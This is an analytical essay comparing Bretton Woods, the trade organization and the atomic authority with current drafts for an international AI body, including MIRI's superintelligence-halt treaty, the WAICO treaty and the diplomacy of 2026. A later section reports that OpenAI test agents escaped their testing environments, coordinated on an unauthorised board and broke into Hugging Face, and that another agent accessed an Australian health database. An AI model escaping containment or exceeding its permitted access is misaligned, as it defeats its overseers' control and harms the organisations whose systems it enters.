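Mikesell's memoir supports part of this. White worked on the Inter-American Bank, and in January 1942 he suggested presenting his stabilization fund at a conference of American republics in Rio de Janeiro. The head of the American delegation wanted a resolution calling for a wider conference to consider it, but Morgenthau insisted on consulting governments outside the Americas first.

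This shows where some of the ideas and experience came from, but not that Latin American governments had much influence over the Fund's terms. They generally preferred White's plan to Keynes's, and their main success at the conference was reducing their required subscriptions to the World Bank. Congress never approved the Inter-American Bank, but working on the proposal gave White's staff practice in designing an international lender. Officials can also get such practice by building small institutions step by step.

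### Three American blueprints compared

All four explanations concern a single success. The United States also proposed a trade organization and an atomic authority in the same decade, and neither opened. The leading power and the period were nearly the same in all three cases. All three proposals also had detailed texts, although the atomic one left out voting and penalties.

| | Monetary fund | Trade organization | Atomic authority |
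|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the other main party | With Britain, April 1944 | With Britain, by the end of 1945 | None with the Soviet Union |
| Cost of refusing | High for Britain, which needed American money | Low for the United States, which already had GATT | Low for the Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb |
| Congress | Approved in July 1945 | Never authorised membership | The plan never got that far |
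| Timing | Approved a month before the war ended | Reached Congress 44 months after the war | UN commission voted 16 months after Hiroshima |
| Result | Opened in 1946 | Abandoned in 1950 | Talks ended in 1949 |

Odell suggests that negotiators do best when they reach agreement with one or two dominant powers before inviting everyone else. The Americans did this with Britain on money and trade. On atomic energy they needed the Soviet Union, but Baruch presented his terms in public without first reaching agreement with it. Prior agreement therefore distinguishes the atomic authority from the other two institutions, but it doesn't explain why the Fund opened and the trade organization didn't.

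Britain supported the trade agreement less than the other one, and had accepted it partly to get a loan. At Geneva in the summer of 1947, with a currency crisis approaching, American negotiators pressed for early limits on trade discrimination. A British minister refused because he knew Britain would have to break the promise at once. He said a vague compromise "would be a hoax". Britain signed only after the Americans relaxed the conditions.

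The Soviet Union refused both the Fund and the atomic authority. Its refusal ended the plan for the authority, but the Fund's other members went ahead without it. By staying out of the Fund, the Soviet Union gave up borrowing rights based on a $1.2 billion quota. Edward Bernstein, White's deputy, recalled in the discussion of Ikenberry's paper that the Soviet Union had asked the United States for a $10 billion loan, turned down an offer of $1 billion, and then decided not to ratify. A larger loan might have changed that decision, although Mikesell says the Soviet government never gave its reasons.

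By refusing the atomic plan, the Soviet Union gave up only the promise of a share in future plants, and it could continue its weapons programme. In trade, the American refusal mattered most. GATT had already brought tariff cuts by the time Congress received the charter of the proposed trade organization, so Congress could ignore the organization without losing those cuts.

The Roosevelt administration needed Congress to approve the Bretton Woods agreements. It remembered that the Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles, so it put members of Congress, including leading Republicans, on the delegation to the conference. Even so, the chairman of the House Banking Committee warned Morgenthau in March 1945 that most of the committee opposed the bill. Senator Robert Taft said that lending to poor and unstable countries through the Fund would mean "pouring money down a rat hole".

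The Treasury responded with a national campaign. It sent officials on speaking tours and helped journalists write supportive articles, one titled "Bretton Woods or World War III". A retailers' federation wrote to 1.8 million stores. According to Odell, letters to Congress were heavily in favour by mid-May, Morgenthau accepted some minor amendments, and the bill passed each house by more than two-thirds.

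Mikesell, who made two coast-to-coast speaking tours, describes the speeches as full of unrealistic promises. He credits the result to party loyalty and White's success in linking the Fund with peace, rather than to confidence in its economics. White's draft helped by limiting the American contribution to what Congress might accept, but the campaign was also needed. The Democrats controlled both houses in 1945 and again in 1949, when Truman submitted the trade charter, so a change of party control doesn't explain the different results.

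**Delay after the shock.** In the July 1942 conversation, White also said Congress would be easier to influence during the war than after it. An IMF review of Boughton's biography lists the need to design the system during the war among White's main insights. Consistent with his prediction, the Fund won approval before the fighting ended, while the trade charter went into a long decline afterwards.

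The atomic plan failed even though the UN commission voted on a full plan within sixteen months of Hiroshima, much sooner than governments finished the trade charter. Delay also resulted partly from other difficulties. Pressnell points out that trade talks were bound to go more slowly because so many countries had to bargain over so many things at once. An earlier draft would have shortened the bargaining only if it had also reduced the number of interests at stake.

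The atomic authority, like the trade organization before it, failed despite having a detailed text and a powerful sponsor. We can't use this comparison to rank the four conditions by importance, because all four favoured the Fund. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in sixteen ways, and these cases cover at most three. The cases also influenced one another. Acheson, for example, argued with Keynes about trade in 1941, helped revise White's plan, and then chaired the atomic committee.

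A more serious limit is that all three proposals had both an American sponsor and a draft, so comparing them can't show how any would have fared without American support or without a draft. That requires a separate judgement about what officials would have done instead.

### Effects on founding, speed and form

The atomic draft probably had almost no effect on whether governments created the body it proposed, because Stalin would have refused any version that ended his weapons programme. The trade draft at first made a trade organization more likely, but it did not help enough to get the organization through Congress.

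The Fund is harder to judge because the most realistic alternative was Williams's key-currency plan, which could have worked through agreements between a few governments instead of a fund. Bankers were still promoting the plan to Congress in 1945, and Britain asked the United States for a loan that autumn. If the United States had entered the loan talks without a monetary agreement, it might well have stabilised the pound and left the rest for later. Having a finished text therefore probably made a worldwide fund meaningfully more likely. Power alone doesn't explain the outcome, since the key-currency plan would also have suited American interests.

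**How fast they found it.** The effect on speed was larger. White produced his first outline in December 1941 and Congress approved the Fund in July 1945, 43 months later. If the same work had begun when the war ended and taken as long, the Fund would have reached its vote in Congress around March 1949:

August 1945 + 43 months = March 1949

That is one month before Truman submitted the trade charter. Officials with no war to distract them might have worked faster, but they would have had to negotiate during the Cold War and with less American goodwill towards new institutions.

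The Fund was founded early, but according to Mikesell it could not operate fully until Europe had recovered with the help of the Marshall Plan. Britain made the pound convertible in July 1947, as its loan agreement required, but soon had to suspend convertibility. Pressnell estimates that the suspension immobilised about 40% of the Fund's main resources.

Drafts had their clearest effect on the form an institution took, within limits set by the interests of the strongest government. White's method of selling particular currencies, which the American exchange fund had also used in the 1930s, left members without a general way to offset surpluses against deficits. Mikesell writes that this gap led to a separate European Payments Union in 1950. White resisted Keynes's remedy partly because it would have increased what the United States had to lend, so interests mattered too. But Mikesell thinks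 White never faced the full implications of his design, which suggests that part of the weakness survived because it was already in the draft.

White's plan also made the system rely on dollars for reserves, which had worse consequences. Growing world trade required an ever larger supply of dollars, and the economist Robert Triffin observed in the late 1950s that this would eventually undermine the dollar's value. In his 1998 article, Boughton calls this a "fatal flaw" and attributes it to White's victory over Keynes in the argument about the Fund's independence.

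Engelsberg Ideas' *World order* disputes that the postwar settlement followed a coherent design, and compares it to a cathedral that builders improvise over generations. The comparison fits trade well, where rules written for one organization ended up in a stopgap agreement. It fits the Fund less well, because the Articles of 1944 kept the basic structure of White's draft of April 1942.

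## Which designs for an international AI body are already written, and how complete are they?

Weaknesses in White's 1942 draft caused the Fund problems for decades, so any AI draft that might reach a negotiation is worth examining closely. Two texts are detailed enough to compare clause by clause. One is a research institute's proposal for the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to superintelligence development. The other is the founding treaty of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026.

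### A US–China halt to superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has worked on the dangers of AI for more than two decades. It contains fifteen draft articles, each with a commentary and historical precedents. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Governments that joined would promise not to build it, to stop anyone on their territory from building it, and at least not to obstruct each other's reasonable efforts to prevent it elsewhere.

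Scher and colleagues wrote for a crisis window, although they don't use the term. They concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but they want "prepared measures for negotiation and rapid adoption" to exist once leaders are. They borrowed much of the structure and some of the wording from arms-control treaties. The exit clause, for example, closely follows the Chemical Weapons Convention's. They caution that a precedent shows governments can agree to a mechanism but doesn't guarantee that it will work for AI.

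The agreement is closely related to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the institute's leaders. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book's website has an annotated draft treaty from the same institute, with the same core provisions to limit training, monitor chips and ban some research. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Scher and colleagues set the limit at sixteen, but say governments might have to lower it to eight. The comparison below uses their agreement, which is the later text.

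### Limits on training

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training a model takes an enormous number of these. The total measures the size of a training run, however fast or slow the chips are. Scher and colleagues set four levels:

- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations.
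- For further training of a finished model, the ban starts at 10²³.
- Runs of more than 10²² operations that fall below these bans need permission.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

To get permission for a medium-sized training run, a developer would have to report its training code and data to an international technical body and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, so an American company would need a Chinese inspector's signature, and vice versa.

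Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose to limit computing power instead because governments can measure it. They also set the ceiling low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them extensively. Arms-control treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty obliged the main naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

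The numbers are linked to the sixteen-chip rule. At an optimistic but realistic pace, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the time to reach the level that needs permission is:

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶ per second) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

Someone with these chips in a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the permission rule in just over a week, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ and break the ban.

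### Finding and watching the chips

Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days after the agreement took effect. Governments would register every chip in these clusters, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Private companies could keep their data centres, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger centre and use them remotely.

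This would work better for larger clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The threshold of sixteen chips is well inside the range where they doubt governments could find every cluster.

New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors would watch the factories and track each AI chip until its owner installed it in a declared facility. Governments outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment, which would give them a strong reason to join.

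Inspectors would also have to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or only running an existing one (inference). They could measure power use, install cameras, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it matched. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables would make large-scale training impractical. Better methods would use mechanisms built into the chips, but Scher and colleagues expect these to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, verification would rely on inspectors with continuous physical access. If inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

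This gives the plan a fallback if the technology doesn't work well enough, which the Acheson–Lilienthal report lacked for denaturing. But the fallback would be expensive for businesses that depend on those chips.

### Restricting research

A limit on computing power would weaken quickly if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. On past trends, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would need only a hundredth as many after about four years:

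10²⁴ ÷ 3^4.2 ≈ 10²²

At that point, someone could train it in about a week on sixteen unmonitored chips. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the required computing by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

They would therefore ban or control research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Researchers could not publish or teach prohibited research. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. The technical body would decide which research is permitted, controlled or prohibited, and could revise those decisions.

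To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. Both groups are small enough to watch. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed.

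Lilienthal's consultants wanted to avoid tracking scientists, but Scher and colleagues accept it as a drawback. They acknowledge that an authoritarian government could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but argue that superintelligence under a company's control could give between one and ten people far more dangerous power.

### Two countries with a veto

The Acheson–Lilienthal report left open who would control the atomic authority, but Scher and colleagues describe control of their proposed body in much more detail. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would make all the main decisions by consensus. It would appoint the technical body's director-general for four years, renewable once, and either country could overrule the technical body. In an emergency, the director-general could change the training limits, the size of cluster covered by the rules,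 or the definition of banned research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

Other countries would have very little say. They could recommend amendments, and the Council could invite some of them to its discussions, but an amendment would bind everyone as soon as the United States and China agreed to it. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the board of governors behind the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which is the IAEA's 35-member board. They leave room for more countries to join the Council and expect some powerful ones to demand a seat.

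The consensus rule could make it hard to establish that the United States or China had cheated. A government that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. But the Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, so either power could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also prevent the Council from finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it.

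Scher and colleagues keep the veto, which avoids a fight like Baruch's, and allow governments to act without the Council. The United States and China would each run their own verification through their intelligence services, using everything the technical body collected. Any party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions". It should normally try sanctions first, but could then sabotage a data centre electronically, seize its chips or bomb it. The party would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended.

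The other parties would promise in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression. A nuclear power is unlikely to keep that promise if another nuclear power bombs its data centres. The threat would be more credible against smaller countries, which also have no veto.

A government that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It would still be open to attack afterwards.

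### How long would the halt hold?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their plan was technically good enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but they were less confident about later adoption. They estimate that an American pause without China would gain around six months, and that a joint pause not imposed on other countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. With global enforcement, they want the halt to last as long as necessary, potentially decades, but they say it is hard to predict how well enforcement would work.

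Scher and colleagues worry that the plan relies on progress continuing to require huge training runs. Newer models get some of their ability from doing more computation while answering, which a limit on training doesn't cover. The researchers also worry that the chips would still exist, so a government that openly broke the agreement could start training at once, leaving others little time to react. Destroying the chips might lengthen the delay to a decade or more, but they judged the loss of useful AI services too great.

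Scher and colleagues' most time-sensitive assumption, made in August 2025, was that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. If existing models could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to monitor how people used them, which Scher and colleagues call more invasive and possibly impractical. By late 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of research at the leading companies, so only a year after publication the text would probably need a new article on inference before anyone could use it. More than two years passed between the first version of White's draft and Bretton Woods, but the technology of central banking did not change in that time.

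### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments founded WAICO without a crisis. China proposed it on 26 July 2025, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (RCC, 2026), a notice from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. Governments signed the treaty less than a year later, on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The United States and the members of the European Union did not join.

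According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the treaty aims to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between countries with and without the technology, and address risks together. It covers only civilian AI. WAICO's functions mostly involve bringing governments together. It would match countries that need AI services with countries that supply them, train officials and experts, encourage open-source development, and help members align their strategies, rules and technical standards.

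None of these functions includes inspecting a data centre, licensing a model or limiting a training run. Magliveras thinks WAICO could still produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. These would bind only its members, and several of the most advanced developers are American.

WAICO has two organs, a Council of all members and a Secretariat. The Council has a quorum of two-thirds of the members and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and if all 20 voted, 14 votes would carry a decision. (Magliveras says 13, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3.) China has no veto under this rule, although as host and initiator it will presumably have more influence than its single vote gives it.

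The treaty takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras points out that in a three-member organisation, two members could hold a meeting, and if one abstained, the other could decide alone. He thinks the low threshold should get WAICO running early but leave its future in doubt if few others ratify.

More governments have signed since. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam among the signatories on 31 July. In November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the country's legislature had ratified the treaty and that WAICO had 38 founding members (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*). He described China as taking the lead in ratifying, so the treaty may not have had its three ratifications by then.

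Some supporters wanted a much stronger organisation. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a legal essay that appeared eight days after the signing, takes the IAEA as its main model and proposes a WAICO with binding safety standards and the means to monitor compliance. Governments would begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets out principles and creates bodies, and add obligations later through protocols. Separate bodies, each with its own voting rules, would test advanced models and share computing power. The essay describes the parts of the institution but doesn't draft the articles, so negotiators would still have to write the treaty.

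### How complete are the texts?

In the table, "settled" means the text contains a rule officials could apply, whether or not governments would accept it. The WAICO column relies mainly on Magliveras, and "unclear" marks points where he mentions no rule.

| | Scher and colleagues' agreement (November 2025) | WAICO treaty (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Settled: prevent anyone from building superintelligence | Vague: cooperation on civilian AI, wider access and shared rules |
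| Members | Vague: the United States and China first, then as many as possible; no procedure for joining | Settled: open to all states, with the Council's approval |
| Trigger | Blank: depends on leaders becoming alarmed | Blank: not tied to any event |
| Thresholds | Settled: 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations; clusters above sixteen H100s | Blank |
| Verification | Vague: registers, inspectors and interviews, with many methods left for later | Blank |
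| Voting | Settled: consensus of the United States and China | Settled: consensus, then two-thirds of those voting |
| Enforcement | Settled on means, from sanctions to military strikes; vague on what counts as "credible evidence" | Unclear |
| Money | Vague: Council members pay, with no budget or shares | Vague: annual contributions based on postal-union classes, plus donations and project income |
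| Entry into force | Blank | Settled: three ratifications |
| Amendment | Settled: the United States and China agree | Unclear |
| Exit | Settled: twelve months' notice and surrender of chips | Settled: at least a year's notice |

Some of the gaps in Scher and colleagues' agreement are technical. In seven places it leaves details to annexes that nobody has written, including the exact definition of an AI chip, the steps of chip production that inspectors would watch, and how to monitor an approved training run. Engineers and lawyers could draft most of these annexes now, without waiting for governments. Rules for monitoring from inside a chip will have to wait until there is technology that can do it reliably.

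The clause on entry into force is missing because, although it would be easy to draft, it is hard to decide which countries must ratify. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests required ratification by 44 named countries and has never taken effect because several of them refused. WAICO needs ratification by any three countries. An agreement to halt superintelligence would be pointless without both the United States and China, and perhaps without a few others, but naming those others would give each of them a veto.

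Taiwan's role is another political gap. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as an equal party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an existing arrangement in which Taiwan, which is outside the non-proliferation treaty, lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites through an agreement with the United States. They also leave open who else would sit on the Council. Their fifteen articles contain no test for ending the halt. The accompanying paper suggests conditions such as a long record of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, but governments would have to agree on who judged that.

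Some of the numbers that look settled are still provisional. Scher and colleagues call their thresholds guesses that need more study. A small change in the ceiling would affect which companies had to stop and which countries could still catch up, so governments would bargain over it much as they bargained over quotas at Bretton Woods.

Money may be a smaller obstacle. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, estimates that political coordination for an international AI organisation would cost roughly $50 million to $500 million. Britain's AI safety institute alone has a budget of £100 million. Scher and colleagues give no estimate for the continuous inspections they want, which would presumably cost much more.

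WAICO's gaps mean that a government gives up almost nothing by joining, which helps explain why the treaty was signed so quickly. WAICO's Council can create new bodies and write its own financial rules, so members could add functions later. The treaty does not address the political question of whether they would ever agree to limits on their own AI development.

The two texts have different supporters. WAICO has the support of the governments that signed it, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. He called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping announced in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Scher and colleagues name no government that supports their agreement, and say that even the people who commented on their drafts don't necessarily endorse it.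 The closest it has to public backing is an October 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. They signed the statement before the agreement came out, so they endorsed the aim of a ban but not the agreement's provisions for a council with two vetoes or the bombing of data centres.

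## Did any ready design shape the response to the AI incidents of 2026?

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025, intending it for a time when leaders were alarmed enough to want it. The first serious test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents had escaped from their testing environments and coordinated on an unauthorised message board, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an overview from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

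The break-in only partly fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. It was sudden and rare and had an identifiable victim, but it did far less harm than Chernobyl or COVID-19. Birkland also expects officials and the public to learn of an event at the same time. That didn't happen in a related case in Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government health database in June. The government learned of it only in September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it on the 23rd.

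Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate that month, compared with five four years earlier. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the incidents, though, because the earlier debate took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The leaders' call of 21 September

Norway and Finland led the first joint response. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, signed a one-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution". The institution would set standards, enable verification,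 and bring governments together when AI passed certain levels of capability.

This is far from a blueprint, because the signatories gave the institution three functions but no powers, members or voting rules. A government could also "explore" the idea for years without founding an institution. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the appeal as a call for binding international oversight, which is stronger than the third request.

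The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, did not sign. Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign either, nor did any other permanent member of the Security Council.

### The Security Council on 23 September

France held the Council's presidency that month and used it to call a meeting on AI and international security. The Council had debated AI a year earlier, according to the United Nations meeting record, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. The meeting was a briefing, so members had no text to negotiate.

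The four invited speakers largely agreed about incidents. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted countries to notify each other of incidents that matter to global security. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let governments check each other's commitments.

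Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called for stronger global standards for disclosing incidents and suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents had done. He also criticised science-fiction imagery and fear-based accounts of AI, and said they should not drive decisions. In Xinhua's account, none of the four asked for a new agency.

The permanent members were much further apart. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for international regulation. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause development or create a new global governance structure. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*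 (尚 and 谭, 2026) reported that Russia's deputy representative wanted each country to decide on its own controls.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against exclusive technology blocs and said countries should be free to choose any AI they like. However, China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

The incidents did not change the United States' position on global governance. At the Council's debate in September 2025, it had opposed every multilateral initiative on AI (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*). On 25 June 2026, weeks before the break-in, a senior State Department official presented AI as an opportunity that governments should not approach mainly through restriction (Prokerala, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In late September, President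 Trump was still calling for AI to stay "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026).

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump was more willing to deal with China alone. Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and at the end the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November", and the Chinese government wrote "in November". The White House also called the subject "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI and is unrelated to superintelligence as Scher and colleagues define it.

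The statements refer to a "next" exchange because officials had already discussed AI once, during trade consultations the previous weekend (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the incident channel at those talks, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two countries therefore used an existing negotiation with its own staff and timetable. Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline.

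As Berkowitz points out, nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. In early October, Wallstreetcn published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese account with links to state media. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short and that the November meeting would take up specifics. The commentary lists questions that were still open: which events a country must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't. The US–China announcement answered none of these, whereas the IAEA's 1985 guidelines had given rough answers to the first and third before Chernobyl.

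Public progress was slow afterwards. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman would not say when the dialogue would meet or who would attend, and referred the question to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). On 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent had described the dialogue as established but the channel as still being set up. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the meeting date. It is unclear whether the two sides met by the end of the month.

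### From an institution to a "cooperation mechanism"

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further than the leaders' call by suggesting a legal form. On 26 September he told the General Assembly that governments should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar reports that Balakrishnan also saw a possible need for an institution to set technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union and the IAEA do in their fields. Turkey's president also called for a common legal framework.

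Balakrishnan also said it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. His government wanted new rules and possibly a new institution, but it had ruled out a halt, which was the central purpose of the most detailed design available that September.

The next joint text was the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had also signed the September call, while France, Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain were new. The other fifteen countries from September, including Germany and Singapore, are not on the Paris list, and neither are the United States, China and India. OpenAI and Hugging Face signed, as did Anthropic and Microsoft, but Google did not.

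The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They looked to existing bodies, such as the network of AI safety institutes, for the technical work. Developers promised to have a way to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, which would cover agents being tested, like those in July. National authorities would still set safety standards.

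The Paris text no longer called for an international institution. The signatories only recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", and only for reporting incidents and other warning signs. The September call had also used the word "explore", but for an institution with three functions, while the Paris text left open whether a mechanism would be useful at all. This may be partly because companies and four new governments had to accept the wording, but there is no public record of the drafting to confirm it.

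António Guterres then asked countries to develop a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), a report of 24 November. That would be much faster than the response to COVID-19, when governments took 22 months just to agree to negotiate. Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, so he can't hold anyone to that deadline. In September, a candidate to succeed him had called for AI regulation similar to that of nuclear weapons (Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026)).

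### Influence and resemblance

None of these steps requires a government to found an institution, but some of their wording and structure came from earlier sources. The table separates sources documented in the public record from earlier ideas that merely look similar.

| Step | Documented source | Similar idea, no documented link |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' call, 21 September | The recent incidents; unnamed "existing international mechanisms" | Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" |
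| US–China channel, 25–26 September | AI talks within the trade consultations | The Cold War hotline |
| Singapore's suggestion, 26 September | The telecommunication union and the IAEA, as models for an institution | Earlier suggestions of a framework convention for AI |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Five earlier initiatives, which the signatories list | None evident |

The Paris signatories were the most open about their sources. They list the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 wrote a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the voluntary safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. They also list a G7 meeting on AI at Evian, the Security Council meeting and the September call. The first three came before the break-in, so the declaration has documented sources in earlier work. But these were voluntary codes and meetings, and none was a design for an institution. Neither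 the September call nor the Paris Declaration mentions Scher and colleagues' agreement or the World AI Cooperation Organization.

Many people had proposed similar things, so a resemblance between a proposal and the response is weak evidence of influence. For example, an expert in *Watch live day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (Chan, 2025) suggested a framework convention for AI a year before Balakrishnan did, and the Völkerrechtsblog essay recommended one in July 2026. Balakrishnan spoke of "the idea of" a convention, as though his listeners might already know it. He could have taken it from either source, from his own officials, or from the climate convention of 1992.

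*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), published in January 2026 by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argued that the UN must lead on governing AI. The Norwegian government paid for it. Eight months later Norway's prime minister was the first name on an appeal for UN members to explore creating an institution. This is weak evidence that the paper influenced the appeal, because the paper was advice for a different UN process, and a government that already favoured UN leadership would be likely to fund the paper and sign the appeal anyway.

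The UN's scientific panel is the best-documented case of an earlier design shaping the response. An advisory body recommended such a panel in September 2024, as CSIS notes, and the General Assembly created it the following year. In September 2026, as the Assembly was opening, the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. Its co-chair addressed the Security Council two days after the leaders' call. The proposal was useful in the crisis because governments had already acted on it.

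Agreement among experts probably mattered too. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that incident sharing was already under discussion at France's G7 meetings before the July break-in. By the autumn, the four speakers at the Council, the September signatories, Washington and Beijing, and the Paris signatories all wanted some version of it. After Chernobyl, governments had also found it easiest to agree on warning each other. The break-in made incident sharing more urgent, but the idea was already familiar and required little of governments.

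The response would probably have looked much the same if nobody had written either full treaty text. This judgement could change as records and memoirs appear. Officials often read drafts they never cite, and Mikesell published his account of the Bretton Woods quotas fifty years after the conference.

### What campaigners say their planning achieved

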